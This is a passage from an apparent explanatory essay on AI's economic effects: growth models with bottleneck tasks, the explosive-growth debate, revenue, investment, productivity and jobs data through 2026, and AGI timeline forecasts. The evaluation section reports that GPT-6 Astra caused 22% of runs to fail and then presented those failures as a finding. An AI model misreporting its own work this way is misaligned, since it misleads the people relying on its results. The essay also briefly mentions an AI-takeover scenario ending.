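The gains in the table are one-time increases in the *level* of output. If half of all tasks became free over 20 years, with *s* at 0.5, output would quadruple, which would add about 7% a year to growth over that period. Growth from this source would then stop unless the share of work left to people kept shrinking, from a half to a quarter to an eighth.

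The formula also shows how much automation a given growth rate requires. Suppose the world economy would otherwise grow by 3% a year. The next table shows what share of tasks would have to become practically free within ten years to raise annual growth to 6%, 10% or 30% for that decade.

| Yearly growth for ten years | *s* = 0 | *s* = 0.3 | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 0.3, nobody changes jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
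| 6% | 25% | 18% | 13% | 49% |
| 10% | 48% | 37% | 28% | 78% |
| 30% | 90% | 80% | 69% | 99.6% |

AI that made a quarter of the world's work practically free would be far short of AGI, yet it could double the growth rate for a decade if people were able to change jobs. Growth of 30% would require AI to do much more of the work. Jones and Tonetti assume, in their example of cognitive automation, that the tasks a remote worker could do account for about half of all pay. AI that did all of these tasks would meet a definition of AGI limited to desk work. It could support growth of around 10%, but without capable robots growth would fall well short of 30%. These figures are upper limits, because firms would also have to adopt the AI within the decade, and few tasks would become entirely free.

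Clancy's model helps explain why past automation did not speed up growth. Suppose machines take over 1% of research tasks each year, which leaves 1% more workers for each remaining task. If new ideas also become 1% harder to find each year, the two changes cancel out and growth stays steady. He thinks this roughly describes the 20th century, when people automated an enormous amount of work and growth did not accelerate.

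### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti call bottleneck tasks *weak links*. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of computers that can invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth will accelerate only when machines can do the vast majority of the tasks that now hold it back.

In their joint paper, Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Automation therefore raises growth mainly by moving tasks from people to faster-improving machines. They calculate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they had, at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared.

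These figures rest on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and to judge how far each had been automated in different years. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the machines' advantage in private business could be as small as 0.1 points a year.

The paper then projects the process forward, with automation speeding up research as well as production, so that better ideas lead to more automation, which leads to more ideas. But growth accelerates slowly if AI continues the pattern of American business as a whole. It reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are just 13% higher than they would be on the old trend. In a second scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches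 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, a sign that the model no longer describes reality. This scenario also starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate, so it is better treated as a limiting case than as a forecast.

Jones and Tonetti also vary whether machines ever take over the last tasks. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. If machines can do everything, growth explodes. But in the slower scenario, growth looks the same in both cases for 75 years. So for most of this century, how fast AI spreads through the economy may matter much more than whether some jobs always require people.

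Critics also dispute the assumed speed of automation. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links, which economists regard as a serious constraint. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) cites growth of 13% by 2040 as Jones's fastest scenario, somewhat above the figure in the March 2026 draft of the paper. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones allows. The weak-links model produces slow growth because Jones and Tonetti use past speeds of automation, but it also allows AI to take over tasks faster than computers did.

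### When machines can do all the essential work

Full automation changes what limits growth. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Yale economist Pascual Restrepo studies an economy in which computers can do any valuable work, including physical work, if they have enough computing power. He divides work into two types. Growth eventually stops without more *bottleneck work*, such as producing energy, growing food or advancing science. *Supplementary work*, which might include hospitality, crafts and literature, is valuable, but the economy can keep growing without more of it.

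In this model, machines eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some supplementary work without them. Until then, production needs both people and machines, so doubling the machines does not double output. Afterwards, their contributions add together, and an extra worker is worth only as much as the computing power that would do the same job. Once computing power vastly exceeds what people contribute, doubling it roughly doubles output, and the economy grows as fast as its stock of computing power.

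Labour's share of income falls towards zero, because wages stop rising while output continues to grow. But total wages never fall below their level before AGI, provided that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If land or energy is also scarce, people have to compete with machines for it and could earn less than before.

Restrepo finds no infinite explosion, even if AI does all the research, whereas Jones and Tonetti find one under full automation. The results differ because Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given, while in Jones and Tonetti's model a larger economy builds more machines and research keeps improving them. These two effects reinforce each other. Physical limits would stop any real explosion, so the practical question is how fast an automated economy could build chips, power stations and robots before reaching those limits.

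Restrepo's distinction also slightly reduces how much work AI would have to take over. An economy could grow as if it were fully automated while people still served meals and wrote novels, but not while it still needed people to run the power grid.

### The case for and against explosive growth

Clancy and Besiroglu debated what would happen if AI could do most or all human tasks, so they disagree mainly about whether AGI would be *sufficient* for explosive growth. They defined explosive growth as ten times the average rate of the past century for at least a decade. Besiroglu put the chance at 65% and Clancy at 10–20%.

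Besiroglu's argument relies on the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once. Doubling the workers and machines in an economy therefore more than doubles output, because the extra people also produce ideas that everyone can use. For most of history, higher output supported a larger population, which produced more ideas and raised output further. Biology limited the speed of this growth, since human populations cannot grow by more than a few per cent a year. Electricity and computers did not remove that limit, because they could not replace people. The number of AI workers, however, could grow as fast as people could build chips.

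Clancy accepted that economic models point this way, but he doubted that they are reliable so far outside past experience. He expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow AI down. Crops take time to grow and diseases take time to progress. Many jobs generate too little data for AI to learn them faster than an apprentice would. Some customers want a human performer or teacher, and the law requires licences for doctors, trials for drugs and permits for buildings. Other work, such as advertising against a rival, is a contest that adds little to output even if both sides use AI.

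Besiroglu had answers to several of these. A company could test a hundred rocket designs at once instead of one a year, and simulations could replace some experiments. The potential profits would put great pressure on regulators. He thought a shortage of a raw material would matter only if the material was vital, had no substitute even with advanced technology, and was too scarce for its supply to rise tenfold. Clancy replied that much of this was speculation, and that no single bottleneck had to be severe because their effects would accumulate. Industries with no bottlenecks might improve explosively, but their products would become so cheap that they made up little of GDP.

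Besiroglu and Clancy agreed on more than their odds suggest. Besiroglu conceded that explosive growth most likely requires automation to accelerate or become complete, as Clancy's model implies. He expected it to accelerate because one general system can learn many tasks at once and developers can improve AI by adding computing power as well as by inventing better methods. He also argued that AI could raise output by a factor of ten or a hundred even if it could never do 25% of tasks. The bottleneck formula supports this only if substitution is fairly easy. With 75% of tasks free, a tenfold rise requires *s* to be about 0.4, and a hundredfold rise requires about 0.7. At Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3, output would be about seven times higher. If that increase happened within ten years, growth would still exceed 20% a year.

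Clancy's historical argument is strong evidence against explosive growth from automation at the old pace. It is weaker evidence about AI that automates work several times faster, and his practical objections are reasons to doubt that AI will automate work that fast. By the end of the debate, Besiroglu thought any probability of explosive growth from 25% to 75% was reasonable, given AGI. The low end of that range is not far above Clancy's estimate.

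### Would automating research be enough?

AI might also transform the economy by doing only one kind of work. Holden Karnofsky argued in essays from 2021 that automating science and engineering would be enough. New ideas would make AI better and cheaper, and the additional AI would produce more ideas. This would restart the feedback loop in Besiroglu's argument, even if people still did most other jobs.

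In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI able to automate research completely would be worth much more if it also did everyone else's work. They accept that using it only for research would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, which could be enough to double it.

The main evidence is that formal research has contributed little to growth. American labour productivity rose by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022, and Erdil and Barnett attribute about 0.4 percentage points of this to private and public research. About half of the growth came from more equipment and buildings, and the rest came from sources such as better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research workers, so there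 is far more work to automate outside research.

This probably understates the importance of research. Firms keep buying equipment largely because new technology makes it worth buying. Without new ideas, each additional machine would be worth less than the last, and investment would slow. Some of the growth credited to equipment therefore depends on earlier discoveries. Economic statistics also miss much of the benefit of some research. A cure for cancer, for example, would be worth far more to people than it added to GDP.

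Restrepo's model allows a more direct comparison. Suppose computing power grows by 20% a year and a 1% increase in research spending eventually raises output by about 0.3%, a figure from research that Erdil and Barnett mention. Long-run growth would then be 6% a year if all the computing power went into research, 20% if it all went into production, and 26% if the economy divided it between the two. Broad automation would add much more growth, but research alone would still double the world's growth rate.

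The 6% figure is for AI that can do all the essential work in research. If AI can do only part of that work, the bottleneck formula applies again. To speed up research tenfold, AI would have to take over 90% of research tasks at *s* = 0, or 68% at *s* = 0.5. On Erdil and Barnett's figures, a tenfold speedup would initially raise research's contribution to growth from 0.4 to 4 percentage points a year. Doubling research speed would add only 0.4 points.

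AI may need abilities close to those of AGI to do nearly all of research. Erdil and Barnett judged that only six of 14 tasks medical scientists perform could be done with abstract reasoning alone, including just one of the five most important. The others in that five involved handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples or directing studies. They argue that by the time AI could do all this, it would already have taken over many other, more routine jobs. AI agents have since become better at long projects on a computer, which weakens part of the argument, but laboratory work still requires the ability to handle physical samples.

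AI research is the most plausible exception. It is done mostly on computers, failed experiments harm nobody, and few regulations restrict it. The researchers are very well paid, and the companies that would automate their work understand it better than any other work. AI might therefore take over this research while most of the economy still depended on people, as Cotra expected in the debate with Narayanan.

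Whether this would set off a rapid feedback loop depends on how much AI research relies on experiments. Better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, but those researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Erdil and Barnett calculate that the loop would fade before efficiency had improved tenfold if the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments were 0.7, as it is between labour and capital in manufacturing. They acknowledge that nobody has a good estimate for AI research. Better chip designs could ease the shortage, but factories would still have to make the chips. If the loop did continue, its main product would be more capable AI, so it is more a possible route to AGI than a way to get large economic growth without it.

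## What has AI changed in the economy so far?

No AI system on sale in December 2026 meets the strictest definitions of AGI, such as the expert panel's requirement that a system outperform leading professionals in every desk job. The economic record since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 is therefore a test of what AI can do without being AGI. (Anyone who accepts a looser definition, as Ball did for Claude Opus 4.5, might call the past year an early test of AGI itself.) Interest rates also rose and the pandemic's effects wore off during the same years, so a change in the statistics is weak evidence of AI's effect unless there is also reason to think that AI caused it.

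### Revenue

OpenAI and Anthropic appear to sell most of the world's frontier AI. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that their combined run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. It was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024. Their combined revenue tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025, while technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely double it in a year.

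A run rate overstates a fast-growing company's revenue for the past year, because it treats the latest weeks or months as if they had lasted all year. Anthropic's run rate reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. Its second-quarter revenue was a little over $11.5 billion, according to company documents that Fortune (2026) obtained. Four such quarters would total about $46 billion. The quarterly revenue was still nearly 15 times the $787 million of a year earlier. The combined figure also mixes two accounting methods, because Anthropic counts the full price when customers buy through a cloud platform, while OpenAI counts only its share.

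Revenue is the measure most clearly linked to AI, but it is small relative to the world economy. The generative AI industry takes in nearly $200 billion a year, which You and Bye put at around one-thousandth of world output. If every dollar customers spent on AI saved them three dollars, their net gain would be only two or three tenths of a per cent of world output. Revenue also differs from contribution to GDP, because part of it pays for chips and electricity that other companies supply, and some of it replaces spending on older software.

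Revenue may understate the growth in what customers receive, because AI is becoming cheaper so quickly. The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. The economists Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey estimate that the world spends about $250 billion a year on AI computing power, and they ask whether GDP can capture the rising efficiency of the chips (Conversable Economist, 2026). *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026), a Bank of Canada working paper, adjusts for better chips, better algorithms and additional data centres, and finds that the AI sector's output grew by more than 2,500% in 2024 and again in 2025.

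That figure describes how much AI the industry can supply, but the rest of the economy may gain far less from it if bottleneck tasks limit output.

### Investment in data centres

Epoch AI reports that spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share. This is enough to affect national growth. But construction raises GDP whether or not the finished building is useful, so the boom is better evidence of what investors expect from AI than of what AI has done.

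The effect on measured GDP is smaller than the spending suggests, because much of the equipment comes from abroad and statisticians subtract imports. According to Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026), US investment in computing equipment has nearly tripled since 2023, to about $400 billion a year, and net imports of such equipment have risen almost as much. On paper the two cancel out. The report attributes part of this to an accounting gap, which it illustrates with invented prices for a chip from Nvidia, the American company that dominates AI chip design:

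1. Nvidia pays foreign contractors, such as TSMC in Taiwan, $10,000 to manufacture the chip.
2. A foreign server maker buys the chip from Nvidia for $40,000.
3. An American data centre buys it, inside a server, for $50,000.

US statistics record $50,000 of investment and subtract $50,000 of imports, so the purchase adds nothing to measured GDP. Yet Nvidia added $30,000 of the value by designing the chip in the United States. This design work ought to count as an American export, but no goods left the country and no foreign company paid separately for the design, so the export figures omit it. It is missing from world output too, because Taiwan correctly leaves it out of its own GDP.

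Epoch AI uses Nvidia's US profits as a stand-in for the missing value and estimates that official figures have understated recent US growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year, a meaningful gap when the latest quarterly growth rate was 1.5%. If Nvidia kept growing at the same pace, the gap would approach two points by the end of 2028. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles US GDP, told the researchers that customs documents do not cover such sales. Goldman Sachs had raised a related concern a year earlier, estimating that AI infrastructure had added $160 billion to "true GDP" since 2022, most of it uncounted (Fortune, 2025).

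The gap is real, but other errors in the national accounts are larger. Gross domestic income measures the same output by adding up incomes, and it does include Nvidia's profits, yet in early 2026 it was 0.9% lower than GDP. More importantly, the missing value comes from designing and selling chips, so counting it would make the AI boom look bigger without showing that the chips' users had become more productive.

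### GDP and productivity growth

The figures for 2025 briefly looked like a sign of such gains. US GDP grew by 2.2% while employers added only about 15,000 jobs a month, according to *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article reprinted in The Nightly. The Decoder reports that Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who defines transformative AI by its effect on productivity, estimated that productivity grew by about 2.7% that year. The average over the previous decade was 1.4%. If AI had caused the whole difference and the pace had lasted, it would already have matched what electricity added in the 1920s.

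There are several reasons to doubt it. Brynjolfsson cited GDP growth of 3.7% in the fourth quarter, but the official figure published on 20 February was 1.4%, partly because of a government shutdown. The Economist also notes that output has outgrown employment by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of years since 1950, so 2025 was not especially unusual. A 2026 analysis by the Canadian bank RBC put productivity growth in the latest quarter at an annual rate of only 0.8%, compared with more than 3% when computers and the internet were spreading. The GDP and RBC figures each cover a single quarter, so they are weak evidence either way.

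Better data might not settle the matter, because statisticians struggle to measure the AI tools that firms build for themselves. According to Brookings, growth from these tools may be missing from the national accounts or show up in total factor productivity, where nobody can distinguish it from other improvements. A sector that adopts AI early can look weak while it is investing and strong afterwards.

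Figures for particular industries are more suggestive. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) describes what Gad Levanon, chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, calls the white-collar core, industries that produce over 40% of US GDP with 20% of the country's workers. Their output has kept growing although their employment has fallen by 1.9% since November 2022. One would expect language models to help most in these industries. But employment there peaked in the month ChatGPT appeared, before businesses had time to use it, so something else must have started the decline.

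### Adoption

AI can raise productivity only where people use it, and estimates of its use vary widely. About 20% of US firms use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures in SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review of the evidence by Stanford economists. Technology firms and information-intensive sectors such as finance use it most. In November 2025 the Bureau widened its survey question from AI used to produce goods and services to any use of AI, so its older figures are not comparable with newer ones.

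Surveys of workers show higher rates of AI use than surveys of firms, because a count of firms gives a small shop the same weight as a large bank, and large firms are more likely to use AI. In a nationally representative household survey, over 40% of employed people said they used AI at work. Neither kind of survey shows how much people rely on it. According to SIEPR, firms that have adopted AI mostly confine it to one or two business functions or use it only occasionally.

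In a survey of 1,106 employed adults that Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos published in August 2026, one in five said AI now did work they had once handed to a colleague or contractor. But most businesses are still experimenting with AI, according to a McKinsey survey that SIEPR cites, and only a few large companies have moved well beyond pilot projects. In a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey, 80% of executives said AI had not yet changed their headcount or improved productivity.

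The strongest evidence that AI itself makes a difference comes from studies that compare people working with and without it. SIEPR describes one in a large call centre, where an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% overall and by 30% among novices and less-skilled workers. The most skilled agents gained nothing, and the quality of their answers fell slightly. In Kenya, weaker entrepreneurs who received an AI assistant earned less than similar entrepreneurs without one, apparently because they followed generic advice that did not suit their businesses. Most such studies tested models that are now several generations old.

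Gains like these might be hard to find in national statistics, as a rough calculation shows. If AI made one employee in six 15% more productive and nobody else gained anything, total output would rise by 2.5%, or about 0.6 percentage points a year over the four years since ChatGPT appeared. That would be a valuable improvement, but it could easily go unnoticed in figures that move between 0.8% and 2.7%. The productivity record is therefore good evidence only that AI has not yet had an enormous effect.

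### Jobs

The largest estimate of AI's possible effect on employment comes from a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary (reported in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if growth had continued along its 2005–2019 path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that the shortfall came mostly from employers not hiring people, rather than from layoffs.

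The number of "missing" jobs depends on whether the old trend would have continued without AI, and the researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. They also found that the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below the average since 2021 in industries that use AI widely, but almost unchanged across the wider economy. This links the shortfall more closely to AI, though not conclusively, because technology companies are among the heaviest users of AI and also did much of the pandemic hiring.

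Comparisons between occupations suggest that AI has had a smaller effect on unemployment. According to SIEPR, unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. However, this comparison leaves out graduates who have never had a job, because they have no occupation, and they may be the people most affected. Unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years.

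Brynjolfsson and two colleagues found that employment of young software developers and customer service agents fell after ChatGPT's release, while older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. But other researchers found that hiring in occupations exposed to AI began to decline after the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before the release. When Brynjolfsson's team added controls for other explanations, the fall among young workers became notable only in 2024. By then models were much better and more firms were using them, so AI is a plausible cause of the later decline.

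Evidence from firms that already use AI shows little sign of job losses. In the Census survey, only 5% of firms report any effect on employment, and gains are as common as losses. A large Danish study found that AI had changed how people spent their time at work but not yet their employment, hours or earnings. In another study that SIEPR cites, employment at firms that adopted AI grew by 10% over the next two years, though firms that were already growing may have been more likely to adopt it. Losses in a few occupations could also leave the national figures almost unchanged, because the jobs that seem most at risk make up a small share of total employment (Axios, *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine*, 2026).

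Layoffs are more visible but harder to interpret. Companies increasingly cite AI when they announce them, but SIEPR notes that some of these companies apparently wanted to reverse earlier over-hiring or free up cash for AI investment. Human resources executives see AI's influence more in merged roles and decisions not to hire, which do not show up as layoffs.

### High scores and unreliable work

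These effects can seem oddly small given how well AI models do on tests of ability. Epoch AI investigated the discrepancy by trying to automate its own staff's work. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models in the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

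That score is less impressive than it sounds, because the models tended to meet the easier requirements. They could suggest promising directions for research but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot study, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' responses so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures, which it had caused, as an important finding about the models. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 included so much information that the result was hard to read.

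Epoch AI tested newer models in its next round, in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two that led Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. In October, according to Mantell and Stewart, GPT-6 Astra also shared first place on that index but fell well short on Epoch's own work. A model can therefore lead on benchmarks and still not be reliable enough to take over an employee's tasks.

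AI work that is only partly right may save little time. Suppose a report takes a researcher ten hours. If an AI draft has serious faults, the researcher might spend three hours finding them and four hours correcting them, saving only three hours. A model the researcher could trust would save all ten. The last improvements in reliability could therefore be worth more than all the earlier ones, and economic effects could arrive much more suddenly than one would expect from test scores.

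Epoch AI has seen this happen on a small scale. It dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step. The scores therefore leave out some of the work AI can already do. One research group's tasks are a narrow sample, but agents have also done badly on more varied work. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* describes the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on paid freelance projects. The best agent completed 2.5% of them to a professional standard in late 2025, and still under 5% in mid-2026, before the latest models came out.

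### Which yardsticks has AI met?

The table compares the record with several of the yardsticks for economic change.

| Yardstick | What it requires | Record to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable effect | A visible contribution to output | Met, through investment and chip design |
| Electrification in the 1920s | About one extra point of productivity growth a year, for a decade | Not shown; one strong year, of uncertain cause |
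| Doubled US growth | About 4% a year | Not met; GDP grew by 2.2% in 2025 |
| Transformative productivity growth | Three to five times the historical average | Not met; the highest estimate for 2025 is just under twice the ten-year average |
| Explosive growth | Over 30% a year worldwide | Not remotely met |

AI short of AGI has changed the economy, but so far mainly because companies are spending so much to build it. The gains from using it are real in some jobs and may be large enough to add a few tenths of a percentage point to national growth, though nobody has demonstrated this. The record is strong evidence that the models of 2026 have not yet transformed the economy, but much weaker evidence about what the same models could do eventually, since electricity took about 40 years to have its main effect. Productivity growth that stayed well above its old average after the construction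 boom ended would be far better evidence that AI is transforming the economy than another year of rapid revenue growth.

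## Why is a single target year a doubtful forecast?

The models of 2026 have not transformed the economy, so a great deal depends on when more capable ones arrive. People often answer that question with a single year. But "AGI by 2027" is hard to interpret, because it leaves out four things:

- *The event.* AGI that covers only desk work might arrive many years before AGI that can also build houses.
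- *The probability.* The speaker might think that AGI is nearly certain by then, more likely than not, or just likelier in 2027 than in any other single year.
- *The spread.* If AGI doesn't arrive in 2027, it might come in 2028 or in 2060.
- *The conditions.* The speaker might be assuming that nobody tries to slow AI down, or might have allowed for the chance that somebody does.

Even the deadline is unclear, since "by 2027" could mean before the year begins or before it ends.

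In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which Ryan Greenblatt wrote in late 2025, tries to make this prediction falsifiable. Greenblatt inferred that such a system could take over virtually all AI research, most scientific work that people can do remotely, and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. He proposed counting the prediction as false if AI was obviously not capable of this by the start of July 2027.

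Greenblatt also had to guess what probability the company gave its forecast. "We expect" sounds like more than 50%, but at other times the company's leaders used phrases like "could" and "pretty well on track", which might mean 25%. He settled on 50%. His own estimate at the time was 6%. Even with a gap that large, a miss would not settle the disagreement, because half of all well-judged 50% forecasts fail.

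### AI 2027

The best-known forecast built around a single year is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story about a fictional AI company called OpenBrain. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, the small nonprofit that produced it. According to the plot summary in the nonprofit's *Our first project*, AI agents spread by 2026, AI fully automates coding in early 2027, and an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up AI research, follows late that year. The story then splits into two endings, one of them an AI takeover.

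For the authors, 2027 was the mode, the single most likely year for all this to happen, and their medians were later. Many readers took it as the date by which the authors expected it to happen, and in November 2025, seven months after publication, the authors added a note to the foreword explaining the difference. One of them, the blogger Scott Alexander, had been open about it from the start. His launch announcement on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, has the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He explained that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. They kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, and because it "would be annoying to change".

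Other members of the team had medians between the later 2020s and the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which few people would guess from the title. This means that events would probably move more slowly, with roughly a one in five chance of moving at least this fast.

### Why the most likely year comes early

The most likely year can be a bad bet. Suppose a milestone has a 20% chance of arriving in any given year, starting in 2027, if it has not arrived already. The most likely year is then 2027, but there is an 80% chance that the milestone arrives later.

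| Year | Chance that it arrives in this year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 16% | 36% |
| 2029 | 13% | 49% |
| 2030 | 10% | 59% |
| 2031 | 8% | 67% |

The milestone can arrive in 2028 only if it did not arrive in 2027, so the probability for 2028 is 20% of the remaining 80%, which is 16%. The probability for each later year is a fifth of a smaller remainder. The most likely year is therefore 2027, although there is an 80% chance that the milestone arrives later. The median is early 2030.

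In real forecasts, the chance usually rises for a few years before it falls, because today's AI is not yet good enough. The long tail of late dates still has the same effect, and AI forecasts have a further reason to include one. The AI Futures Project expects computing power and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in later years, so if AI misses a milestone during the current boom, reaching it could take much longer.

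Kokotajlo's January 2026 forecast for AGI has this shape. The AI Futures Project defines AGI as AI that equals or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that the most likely year in the forecast is 2028, yet Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that AGI will exist by then. The median is 2030, and the 90th percentile is after 2050.

### How the press reported the delay

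The difference between mode and median caused confusion at the end of 2025, when the AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model with somewhat later dates. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the group had moved automated coding from 2027 to the 2030s and now predicted superintelligence in 2034, rather than in 2027 as in its original scenario.

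The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* identifies the mistake, which several other newspapers also made. They compared the old mode with new figures based on medians. The post gives past medians for Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland, so readers can calculate how much difference this makes for AGI. For this calculation, a year given without a month counts as the middle of that year.

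| Comparison | Old date | New date | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median with his new median | 2028 | December 2030 | 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median with his new median | 2031 | January 2035 | 3.5 years |
| The scenario's year with Kokotajlo's new median | 2027 | December 2030 | 3.5 years |
| The scenario's year with Lifland's new median | 2027 | January 2035 | 7.5 years |

Both men had moved their forecasts later by a few years. Measuring from 2027 to Lifland's figure makes the delay look more than twice as long as it was for either of them. This mistake was easy to make because the model's website showed results based on Lifland's assumptions by default, and several newspapers attributed those results to Kokotajlo.

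The website's dates came from running the model once with every input set to its middle value, so they were not exactly medians either. A proper median is the middle result of many runs with different combinations of inputs, and it can be a significantly different date.

The Independent's summary, "about a three-year delay", was close to the truth, even though the article's two dates for superintelligence are seven years apart. The article also quotes Kokotajlo saying "our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published". The forecasters accepted part of the blame because they had not featured their old medians or their new mode prominently. They report, in the discussion below another copy of the post, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*, that they wrote to each publication. Only one replied, and it denied that its article contained any error.

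### Three forecasts of one milestone

Specifying the milestone and reporting medians would have prevented that confusion, but a median doesn't show the spread. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each forecast when AI will reach the *automated coder* milestone, at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. These were their forecasts in August 2026.

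| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters' 10th percentiles are within five months of each other and their medians are about two years apart, but their 90th percentiles are 40 years apart. Kokotajlo thinks an automated coder is very likely by the spring of 2030, while Lifland sees a one-in-ten chance that it will take until after 2070. They differ this much even though they are colleagues who use the same model and discuss the same evidence. The milestone also covers only one kind of work, so a forecast of AGI should be even less certain.

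All three distributions are lopsided. Lifland's 10th percentile is two and a half years before his median, and his 90th percentile is more than 40 years after it. If he had to give a single year, he would say 2030, which would not show that he also considers the 2060s a serious possibility.

The same forecasters also give different probabilities for a fixed date. Lifland puts the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 at 50%, Halstead at 60% and Kokotajlo at nearly 90%. Someone who trusted them equally would put it at about two in three.

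The August forecasts also assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately holding it back. The chance that an automated coder will exist by a given date must therefore be somewhat lower than the forecasters' figures, by an amount that depends on politics. Their earlier documents implied that they had allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some of them had assumed there would be none.

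### Ord's argument for broad timelines

In 2026, Ord argued that most people should have broad timelines, which spread the probability over decades, rather than short or long ones. One of his two reasons is that well-informed people have disagreed about AI timelines for years. When two equally good experts disagree, each should expect the other to be closer to the truth about half the time. An expert who gives a narrow range of dates is treating most of the others as almost certainly wrong, even though they come from different fields and know things that no one person can assess.

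Second, many experts are very uncertain. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions had the same lopsided shape and overlapped a good deal. Since then, Kokotajlo's forecast has moved later and Erdil's has moved earlier.

Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to a hundred years away. He defines transformative AI as systems that could take over the world if they had the wrong goals, and that are doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Even with this wide range, he gives about a one-in-five chance that it arrives within five years.

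He also thinks listeners misunderstand single years. Most people would take "in four years" to mean between three and five. They treat the named year as a deadline, but a forecaster who gives a median sees a 50% chance that the event will come later. Ord divided Kokotajlo's January forecast by American presidential terms and found a 28% chance of AGI during the current term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later still. Planning only for the most likely term would mean ignoring almost two-thirds of the probability.

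The argument from disagreement is persuasive for anyone who can't judge the evidence directly, which is nearly everyone. It doesn't show how broad a distribution should be, and it weakens if some experts have much better information than others. New evidence can also justify a narrower range. Lifland and colleagues became somewhat more confident in August because three separate methods had given similar dates for an automated coder. But the methods could share a mistake, and the forecasters were still very uncertain.

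### A cloud without an edge

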